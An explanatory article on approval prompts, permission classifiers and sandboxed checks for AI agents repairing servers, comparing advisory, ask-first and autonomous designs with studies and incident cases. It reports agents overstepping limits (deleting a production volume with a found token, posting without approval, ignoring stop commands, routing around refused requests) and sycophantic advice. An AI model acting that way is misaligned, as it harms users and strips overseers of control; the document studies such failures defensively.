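Some systems use a person's behaviour to estimate whether they are too busy to interrupt. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) describes a system that holds back suggestions when a programmer is typing fast, making frequent corrections or running into many errors. An operator in the middle of a serious incident may show all of these signs, so the same rule could withhold the agent's advice when it is most valuable. A terminal agent could instead respond to these signs by shortening its message.

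Staying silent is also risky, because the operator may assume that nothing is wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that withholding some of an AI's predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed cases. An agent that withholds a weak hypothesis about the database should still show "database not ruled out" in its status line.

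## Asking permission to run a command

Suppose the operator of the slow web server accepts the agent's diagnosis, lists the database's longest-running queries, and finds a sales report that started at 08:39, a minute before the database began to slow down. The obvious repair is to cancel that query. The command to cancel it can reach the shell in four ways, which differ in how much the operator has to do and how closely they are likely to check it first.

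### Four routes to the shell

The operator can read the agent's suggestion and type the command. This is the slowest option, but typing gives the operator time to notice if the command names the wrong server. Pasting the command removes most of that advantage.

The agent can instead write the command on the shell's input line and leave the operator to press Enter. In *WinkTerm*, Cznorth describes a terminal program that does this. The operator types a question after a `#`, and the agent can answer by placing a command on the line, which the operator runs, edits or cancels. Editing is useful when the agent has the right idea but the wrong details. The harness must remove line breaks from the agent's text, because the shell can treat a line break as Enter and run the command. WinkTerm's agent can also execute commands itself, so it isn't strictly advisory.

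With an ask-first agent, the operator answers an approval prompt, which is a request to allow or refuse one proposed action.

The last route is a standing grant, in which the operator gives permission in advance for a kind of action or for a particular place. The agent can then act within those limits without asking.

The terminal program iTerm2 combines permission prompts with standing permissions. According to iTerm2's *AI Chat*, an "orchestration chat" can read all the operator's terminal sessions by default but must ask before typing into one. If the operator mentions a session with an @ sign, the agent may act there without asking again. Each grant appears as a message with a Revoke button. The agent always needs approval to open a new session.

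This is a good basic rule, because the operator can remember it and see which grants are active. But an operator who mentions a session only to ask a question about it also gives the agent permission to type there. Attaching a grant to a window is also risky because the permission may still apply if the operator later uses that window to log in to a production server. For production machines, a separate "allow" button that names the machine would be safer.

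### What a good request contains

A request to cancel the sales report might look like this:

```
Target:    db-1 (production database)
Command:   SELECT pg_cancel_backend(pid) FROM pg_stat_activity
           WHERE pid = 48213 AND query_start < 'today 08:40'
Purpose:   stop the query that is slowing the web server
Evidence:  query began at 08:39; response time rising since 08:40
Expected:  this query ends; response time falls within a minute
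Dry run:   matches 1 query, the monthly sales report (read-only)
Undo:      not possible; no data lost, but the report must start again
Expires:   10:05, or when this query ends
```

The harness should fill in the target, command and dry-run result from its own records. The model has to supply the purpose and the expected effect, so the operator should treat those lines as unverified claims. The evidence line should link to the measurements.

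In a dry run, a tool shows what a command would change without changing anything. Here, the dry run is the same database search without the cancelling function. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, Google requires every system that its agents use to offer a dry run, so that people and safety software can predict an action's outcome and how widely its effects would spread. Many ordinary commands, such as a restart, have no dry run, and the agent should then say so in its request.

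The undo line matters because many mistakes are permanent. Zhong and colleagues examined reports of file damage and leaks. Among those where they could establish whether recovery was possible, 40% involved harm that could not be fully repaired. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that prompts show whether and how an action can be reversed. The request should name the backup and say when it was made, because "Restore from backup" is too vague.

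Some experimental evidence supports showing this much. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's actions in office tasks. Each person saw one of four prompt designs and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
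|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated in one place | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asked to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient was approved and the filename was harmless, but the agent had built the file from raw invoices. Similarly, a request to send a diagnostic file from a server to a software vendor could be unsafe if the file contains a password from an earlier step.

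Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per design, the difference from the full log could be chance. Stating the consequence did not help when the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Operators see far fewer unsafe requests than these volunteers did, so they have less reason to stay alert. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that approval text can also mislead reviewers by making an action look harmless.

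### Why approval should lapse when the system changes

In PostgreSQL, the number 48213 identifies a connection, which can run many queries one after another. Suppose the sales report finishes while the operator is on the phone, and the same connection starts processing payments. If the request had identified the query by that number alone, a late click on "approve" would cancel the payments. The condition on the start time prevents this, because the new query began after 08:40.

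A time limit helps, but a lot can change on a server in ten minutes. The harness should therefore record the facts the approval depends on and check them again just before running the command. If any have changed, it should discard the approval and ask again, showing what changed. It should also ask again if the agent alters any part of the command, as Hossain and colleagues recommend.

Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up servers and networks from written descriptions, has a check of this kind. It can save a plan that lists everything it would create, change or destroy, and its maker, HashiCorp, says that applying the plan later performs "exactly these actions". According to a reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the saved plan includes a serial number for Terraform's record of the system. That number rises whenever Terraform saves a new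 version of the record. Before applying the plan, Terraform compares the saved number with the latest one. If another operation has changed the record since the plan was saved, Terraform stops and reports that the plan is stale, as a user's error message in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* shows. The serial number covers only Terraform's own record, so the check can miss a change that a colleague made by hand.

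The risk of a command can change even when its target stays the same. Moving users away from a site may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous when the remaining sites are at peak load. Google's control program therefore takes account of current deployments, other incidents and the time of day. Before it runs a change, it also checks that the change relates to an open incident and looks for other actions under way. Engineers can pause all agents' actions with an emergency control. A small team could get much of this protection from a single switch that cancels all pending approvals and standing grants.

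The comparison should cover only facts that matter to the decision. If every new log entry cancelled an approval, the operator would get a stream of repeated prompts and probably stop reading them.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic tested how well people review approval prompts. In auto mode, a model called a permission classifier replaces most of these prompts by deciding whether each proposed action may run.

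A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no damage. The classifier judged the same commands.

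Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
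| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier blocked 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped 6 more commands, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points. The testers blocked only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught.

Testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people face many approval prompts. But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even near the start.

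One likely reason is that the project wasn't theirs. They may also have assumed that the test environment contained nothing valuable. An engineer who would have to repair the production database after a mistake has a much stronger reason to read the prompt. The study was also a vendor's test of its own product, published to support making that product the default. It gives good evidence that routine clicking is a weak safeguard, but much less evidence about how an operator would respond to two prompts during an outage.

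Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model rated how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

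These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they are not rates for ordinary use. If auto mode led to, say, three times as many flagged sessions, it could produce more serious harm overall despite the lower percentage. People who chose auto mode may also have been doing safer work. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, which tested both on the same commands.

Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is consistent with the experiment, because carefully reviewing a few important commands is a different task from approving dozens of routine ones. But a prompt doesn't guarantee that operators will be careful.

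### Evidence from developers' own work

Developers who review their agents' code carefully may still approve the agents' actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the other developers. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

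Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Training on the dangers of agents is therefore unlikely to solve the problem by itself.

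Developers who inspected diffs, which show the exact lines that a change adds or removes, less often approved destructive or privileged commands without looking closely. They were also more careful with secrets, private data and production settings. Careful people may just be more likely to inspect diffs, but a diff also gives the reviewer something definite to check. That is a good reason to include a dry-run result in every request that can have one.

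The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers discarded 380 of the 583 submissions, many because people had answered too fast. Still, developers are more likely to understate careless approval than to exaggerate it.

Failures of this kind in the user's review also contributed to 105 of the 290 public reports of damage that Zhong and colleagues examined, which date from February 2024 to March 2026. In 80 of the 105, the user had turned prompts off or approved everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. Some reports belonged to both groups. In one case, the agent asked permission to run `python3 setup.py`, an ordinary-looking command that runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. The user could not have told from the prompt what that code did.

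### Approving a command or a plan

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan, such as "cancel the sales report, confirm that the database recovers, then reschedule the report for tonight". Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of plans.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so the 97% figure is not proof of carelessness. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, not because they see a danger. Even so, the gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a single command. A plan also shows them the purpose of each step, which is hard to judge from one command.

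An operator who approves "reschedule the report" hasn't seen which schedule the agent will edit. Terraform's saved plans avoid this problem by listing the exact changes. For a server repair, a sensible arrangement is to have the operator approve the plan first and then each command in it that changes state, while read-only checks run without a prompt. Since most repairs involve only a few changes, this shouldn't produce many prompts.

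The operator should also be able to stop between steps. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming everything at the end, when an early mistake can force a complete restart. In the sales report example, if cancelling the query doesn't speed up the database, the diagnosis was probably wrong and the agent should drop the rest of the plan.

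Refusing a request can be as ambiguous as approving one. An interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by other means. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. An operator who refuses a request to restart a server may object only to that command, or to any interruption of service. The prompt should therefore offer two kinds of refusal, "not this command" and "not this approach", and the harness should enforce the second for the rest of the incident.

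### Asking less often

An agent that asks permission more often may be less safe if too many prompts wear operators out. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches that conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate. The paper did not test people, so it can't give a safe number of prompts per day, but the direction of the effect matches Anthropic's experiment.

Standing grants reduce the number of prompts, but people often make them too broad. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any command that began with `python` or `node`, programs that can run any code the agent writes. Permission prompts can encourage broad grants. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, Codex asks to replace a word in a single file and offers the option "don't ask again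 for sed -i". The command `sed -i` edits files in place, so choosing that option would also let Codex change other files without asking.

Software should also not infer standing permission from repeated approvals. Salerno and colleagues found that people often approve familiar requests because they are tired or in a hurry, so an operator's tenth approval of a restart isn't good evidence that they want restarts to happen automatically.

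Asking people to write rules in advance didn't help in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked 60% of the seven, and people helped by an automated reviewer blocked 54%. People who first set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%.

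The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions. Yan can't say why they approved so many. Some people joined the study after random assignment had ended, and all of them went into the rules group, so the groups may have differed. The study also used everyday tasks, and operators may write firmer rules for servers they know well.

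"Never" rules blocked every action they covered, so for a server, a short list of forbidden actions is more useful than a long list of actions that need a prompt. Anthropic's *permission modes* states that deny rules in Claude Code apply in every mode, including the one that turns off prompts. Where possible, the team should back these rules with account permissions.

A permission classifier reduces prompts without requiring the operator to predict anything. Claude Code's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this stops the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision. However, the classifier also lacks the evidence behind a diagnosis, so it could flag cancelling a database query as risky but could not determine whether the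 agent had picked the right query.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage decides whether to block an action, and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower second stage reasons about it and can allow it. In Anthropic's early tests, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic. But in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

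In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Classifiers also miss more when the request is ambiguous. An operator who types "clean up the database" therefore relies on the classifier more than one who names the table and rows.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Anthropic describes several actions the classifier stopped inside the company. In one, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A busy engineer could easily have approved that, because the request and the action were both about access.

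The 89% block rate in the later experiment came from different commands, so it doesn't show that the classifier improved. The experiment also isn't comparable with the Trajectory Labs test, which measured resistance to prompt injection. For an ask-first agent on a server, a classifier works best as a first filter that can refuse clearly dangerous commands at once, so the operator can give proper attention to the few production changes that remain.

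### Judging a command by its effects

Classifiers and human reviewers can't always tell what a command will do from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `make clean && make`, which developers use to delete old build files and build a program again. The program `make` looks up what "clean" means in a project file called the Makefile, so the same command can delete a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

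A careful reviewer could open the Makefile, but it may call a script that calls another script, or a compiled program that people can't read. Caper, the system that Wu, Chen and colleagues built, runs the command first and judges what happened. It works in this order:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the sandbox, which holds the agent's files and has no network access.
2. It runs the command there, records what the command does, and withholds the output from the agent.
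3. It reduces the recording to a short effects report.
4. A separate model compares the effects with the user's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The effects report lists lasting changes to files, including the changed lines when they are short enough. It also lists attempted network connections, output that the agent would see, and any reading of passwords or keys. For each event that could carry data out, it lists the program responsible and the files that program had read. In one example, a script meant to check a project's dependencies read a credentials file and then tried to contact three outside addresses. The full recording was 165 KB, and the effects report was 3.4 KB.

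Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two sets of tasks. The first had 682 tasks in which carrying out a reasonable request carelessly would cause harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper, in 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems, and in 19.7% without any approval system.

The second set had 102 tasks in which a tool the user asked for secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of these tasks, while the other systems did so in 35.3% to 94.1%. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and Caper blocked one of the 102 twins. Caper's wide margin on this set is less surprising than its result on the first, because the researchers built the second set to contain hidden file damage, the kind of harm Caper can observe.

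The effects report mainly reduced false alarms. Without it, the same approving model allowed harm in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. When a model instead predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. This matters on a server, where every false alarm either stops a useful repair or gives the operator another prompt to answer. Safety still depends on a capable approver. With a weaker model, the effects report also sharply reduced false alarms, but a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

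Harm occurred in 62.7% of the hidden-damage tasks under Claude Code's auto mode, one of the six systems. This is consistent with the 89% block rate in Anthropic's experiment because Anthropic used commands whose text was clearly dangerous, while the commands in these tasks looked harmless. The researchers also replaced auto mode's classifier model, so the figure may not match the product customers use.

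Caper can undo a command only because all its effects stay inside the sandbox. Restoring a snapshot can bring back a deleted file, but it can't recall an email, retrieve a password that has reached another computer, or reverse a payment. So Caper cuts off the network while the command runs. It reports any attempt to connect, but the connection fails.

This limits what Caper could do for server repairs, which usually need to change something outside a sandbox. Restarting a live service disconnects its users immediately. Rolling back a production database to a snapshot would erase every order customers had placed since. An operator could run a repair script on a copy of the server first and attach the effects report to the approval prompt, but the copy may have different data and no real traffic. For the sales report, a trial on a copy would show only that the command cancels a query, and the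 operator would still have to decide whether it was the right one.

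## Comparing the risks of advice and autonomous action

The operator may need a minute to read the request to cancel the sales report, while an autonomous agent would have cancelled it at once. The wait keeps pages slow for another minute if the diagnosis is right, but it also gives the operator a last chance to catch a wrong diagnosis before the report is cancelled.

| | Advisory agent | Ask-first agent | Autonomous agent |
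|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Waits for the operator to read, decide and type | Waits for the operator to read and decide | Does not wait |
| Scale of one mistake | Whatever the operator's permissions allow | Whatever the approved command can do | Whatever the agent's permissions allow |
| Chance to correct it beforehand | Operator can check, change or ignore the advice | Operator can refuse | Automatic checks only |
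| Operator's practice | Less diagnosis | Less diagnosis and repair | Little of either on routine faults |

Whether an action can be undone depends more on the command than on whether the agent advises or acts, since a deleted file is lost no matter who deleted it. But the agent's role affects how soon somebody notices a problem. An operator who has just typed a restart command is usually watching if the server fails to come back, whereas an autonomous agent may restart it overnight when nobody is watching.

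An agent's advice can do more damage than the agent could by acting on its own. A designer can give an autonomous agent permission only to restart one web server, but an administrator who follows bad advice acts with their own permissions, which may cover every server in the company.

An autonomous agent's mistakes are harder to interrupt because, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn, they can spread faster than a person's. Telling the agent to stop may not help. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Meta researcher who gave an agent access to an email account and told it to take no action without permission. The agent started deleting messages in bulk and continued despite repeated stop commands until the researcher shut the program down. A stop control therefore has to act on the harness rather than the model.

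### Two cases of bad advice

In March 2026, Amazon's managers reviewed several outages that had hit the company's shopping site and app within a week. According to Amazon, one outage involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that one outage that week kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. Amazon's statement doesn't specify which outage involved the advice, so we can't tell whether the advice contributed to the six-hour one.

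The extent of AI's role is also disputed. Roytburg relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. CNBC reported that a senior manager promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon says no AI-written code was involved in any of the outages, and denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

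Amazon attributes the incident to systems that let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. A staged rollout, which applies a change to a few servers before the rest, would probably have contained the error whatever its source. But the advice was wrong, and a date beside the wiki page might have prompted the engineer to check the advice against the running system.

At Meta that month, an employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer gave the question to an in-house AI agent, which posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. The answer contained inaccurate information. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, another employee acted on it and exposed sensitive company and user data to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours,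 and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson stressed that the agent had only answered a question, and that other checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident. The answer was labelled as coming from a bot, and the employee's reply on the thread showed that they knew this, so a label alone is a weak defence. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* mentions that Meta's internal report cited other, unspecified issues, so the advice may be only part of the explanation.

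In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos of the AI safety company RAIDS AI observes that the agent needed only a person who trusted its output, not privileged access, to cause a breach. But it also needed permission to post. If the harness had held every message to other people for approval, the engineer using the agent could have read the answer first, though that engineer might have missed the error too. A check on the change itself, such as a dry run listing everyone who would gain access to the data, would have been more dependable.

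### Two cases of direct action

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon develops and uses internally. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report, which cites four people familiar with the matter, about a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval.

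Amazon disputes this account and blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. It also told The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

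The two accounts are compatible, since Amazon's explains why the deletion was possible and the Financial Times's explains why Kiro attempted it. On either account, giving Kiro a separate identity without permission to delete production systems would have prevented the interruption. The peer review that Amazon later made mandatory for production access might also have prevented it, if the reviewer had understood the plan.

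PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. Its founder describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it found that two credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of cloud storage. It searched for a token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent the hosting company Railway a single request, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

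The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab.

The agent afterwards produced a "confession" that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to what produced it. The agent's instructions, which are better documented, forbade destructive commands that the user hadn't requested, but they didn't prevent this one.

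PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered narrower tokens, but concedes that this choice wasn't obvious when creating one. Railway's dashboard already delayed such deletions for 48 hours, and Railway has since added the same delay for requests from programs. That delay would have been the most important limit, because it works even if the token permits too much and the agent's judgement is wrong.

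An approval prompt would have been less certain to help. The request identified the volume only by a code beginning `3d2c42fb`, so someone who thought the agent was working in staging could easily have clicked "approve". With an advisory agent, a person would have had to find the token and send the request themselves, and would have had several chances to ask which volume the code referred to.

A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that a contractor with the same access could have made the same mistake. That is true of the deletion, but Abdelwahab points out that a person who notices a serious mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make matters worse.

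Two cases of each kind can't show whether advice or direct action is riskier, because nobody knows how often either goes well. The cases do suggest that a team should have staged rollouts, access previews and delayed deletion in place before it debates autonomy, since these limit the damage whether a person or an agent issues the command.

### What advice has gained at Google

Restricting an agent to advice would make little sense if the advice saved no time. The best evidence that it does save time is a Google A/B test in which AI hypotheses cut the mean time to mitigate incidents by 10%, or six minutes for an incident that would otherwise take an hour.

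Google reports a much larger saving, about 44%, from its investigation dashboards. When an incident begins, the software builds a page of relevant evidence from the alert, similar past incidents and the team's written procedures. It can also run any of more than a hundred checks that product teams have written for their own services. Engineers no longer have to search separate dashboards for the same information.

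The two percentages don't show that dashboards are four times as useful as hypotheses, because the 44% applies only to incidents that the dashboards support. Engineers may already have understood those incidents well enough to write checks for them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues also don't describe how they measured the 44%. The dashboards let engineers start repairs directly from a written procedure, so some of the saving may come from faster repairs rather than better information.

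Google measured its own tools and argues in the same paper for using more of them, so an outside test might find a smaller effect. The paper gives no comparable figure for AI Operator, which makes some repairs without approval. Google's results therefore support giving operators better information, but they don't show how much more time another company would save by letting an agent act without an operator's approval.

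### When review is worth the delay

A simple model can estimate whether a person should review an agent's action before it runs. Let p be the probability that the action is wrong, c the share of wrong actions that the operator catches, H the harm from a wrong action, and D the cost of the delay. Review pays on average when

p × c × H > D, which means c > D / (p × H)

Suppose 5% of an agent's repairs are wrong, a wrong repair costs $200,000, and waiting for the operator costs $2,000. Without review, mistakes cost an average of $10,000 per repair, so waiting is worthwhile only if the operator catches at least 20% of the mistakes.

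| Share of mistakes caught | Average harm avoided | Cost of delay | Net result per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $1,360 | $2,000 | $640 loss |
| 20% | $2,000 | $2,000 | Break-even |
| 80% | $8,000 | $2,000 | $6,000 gain |

Anthropic measured the lowest rate when testers faced a dangerous command among routine approvals. The 80% rate is an assumption about a careful reviewer with good evidence. So with the same agent and server, whether review is worth having depends on its quality.

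Each of the four inputs can change the answer. A $2,000 delay might be five minutes of an outage that costs $400 a minute. If the operator is asleep and takes 30 minutes to respond, the delay costs $12,000, and even perfect review loses money. If the team can undo the repair, so that a mistake costs only $20,000, review could save at most $1,000. Railway's 48-hour delay lowers H in this way for every deletion.

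The model also gives every mistake the same cost. Suppose instead that nine in ten wrong repairs cost $10,000 each and the tenth costs $1.91 million, so the average is still $200,000. An operator who catches all the small mistakes and none of the large ones catches 90% of mistakes but saves only $450 per repair, while one who catches all the large mistakes and none of the small ones catches 10% and saves $9,550. A team should therefore measure which mistakes its operators catch as well as how many.

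Operators also refuse some correct repairs, which the model leaves out. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the most protective prompt refused 14% of safe requests. If refusing a correct repair costs $5,000, refusals at that rate add $665 to the average cost and raise the break-even catch rate to about 27%.

Other safeguards can change which mistakes are left for the operator to catch. If an automatic filter had already stopped 89% of the wrong repairs, the expected harm would fall to $1,100, too little to justify a delay that costs $2,000. But a permission classifier checks for dangerous or unauthorised commands, and it could easily pass a harmless-looking repair for the wrong fault, so the filter's success rate has to be measured on the kind of mistake the agent makes.

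Approval fatigue can also lower the catch rate. An average is a poor guide for a company that can't survive the worst case. A large firm can absorb a $1.91 million loss from one bad repair among thousands, but a firm the size of PocketOS may reasonably pay for review even if it costs more on average than it saves.

The model compares an ask-first agent with an autonomous one. For an advisory agent, D must also include the time the operator takes to carry out the repair, and H must include any mistakes they make in typing it.

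### Loss of operator skill

Operators need practice to catch mistakes, and agents take some of it away. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that trying to preserve manual repair skills is counterproductive once manual repair can't keep up with the volume of work. They want engineers to design the limits on agents and judge the agents' performance.

That argument is reasonable for routine faults, but Google's design leaves the hardest ones to people. AI Operator passes an incident to an engineer when it can't find the cause or when a repair falls outside its limits. If agents handle everything else, that engineer will have had little recent practice at diagnosis. The written history that AI Operator hands over should help, but the engineer needs skill to notice mistakes in it.

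Operators can also lose skills when an agent only gives advice. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, compares the loss of skill to drivers following GPS directions, and a GPS only gives advice. Operators who use an advisory agent do still practice carrying out repairs, because they type the commands themselves. To keep them practicing diagnosis too, a team could have them write down their own hypothesis before reading the agent's on some low-risk incidents, or run occasional drills without the agent. Neither Gwern nor Google measures how quickly operators lose these skills, so a team will have to judge from its own drills how often to hold them.

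### The argument over tools and agents

The idea of keeping AI to an advisory role is older than language-model agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument. Both kinds of program calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent takes the action itself.

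Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can reject that route, and the program has no incentive to trick the driver into accepting it, because its instructions don't reward acceptance. Karnofsky expected that even a very intelligent AI could work this way and would be far safer than an equally capable agent.

One objection was that a tool needs data and collecting data is a form of action. Karnofsky answered that a tool could work from fixed data and explain what else it would collect. People could then let it collect more by itself as they gained experience with its proposals. Terminal agents have gained access in a similar way, first reading pasted output and later running diagnostic commands on a read-only account.

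Gwern argues that tools will be under constant pressure to become agents. Part of the pressure is economic, because waiting for people is slow. If a person accounts for half the time a decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed. The same arithmetic limits what a company gains by removing the person. If approval takes 3 minutes of a 30-minute incident, autonomous action can shorten the incident by at most 10%.

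Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that chooses what to examine learns and reasons better than one that takes whatever it receives. The tests by Bi and colleagues fit this claim, since models found more faults when they chose each check themselves. But those checks only read recorded data, so an agent diagnosing servers can have much of this advantage without permission to change anything. Some faults can be revealed only by an experiment, such as restarting one of two identical servers to see whether its errors stop, and an advisory agent has to ask the operator to do that.

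Gwern argues that human checking does not guarantee safety, because a summary may omit a serious drawback and people check less as their trust grows. Drivers who always follow the suggested route become "appendages" of the navigation program. Operators who run every suggested command would likewise make an advisory agent autonomous in practice. The experiments on reliance suggest this risk is real, though participants often rejected wrong advice.

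An advisory agent might also recommend that it be given more autonomy. *Tools want to become agents* points out that when someone asks a tool for the best plan, the AI itself is one of the most useful resources the plan could include. An agent that sees the same fault every night could sensibly suggest a script that lets it restart the server. It could do so without any hidden motive, and a tired operator may welcome the suggestion. Any advice that would widen the agent's access should therefore be decided on separately, by someone other than the operator handling the incident.

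Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to mislead is harder to apply to today's language models. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that companies train assistants to please people, which encourages them to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). An advisory agent with this tendency might endorse an operator's theory about the new release despite evidence against it, and removing its ability to run commands would not prevent this.

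The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero to develop Scientist AI, an alternative to autonomous AI agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would reward the system for accurate predictions, never for the consequences of making them.

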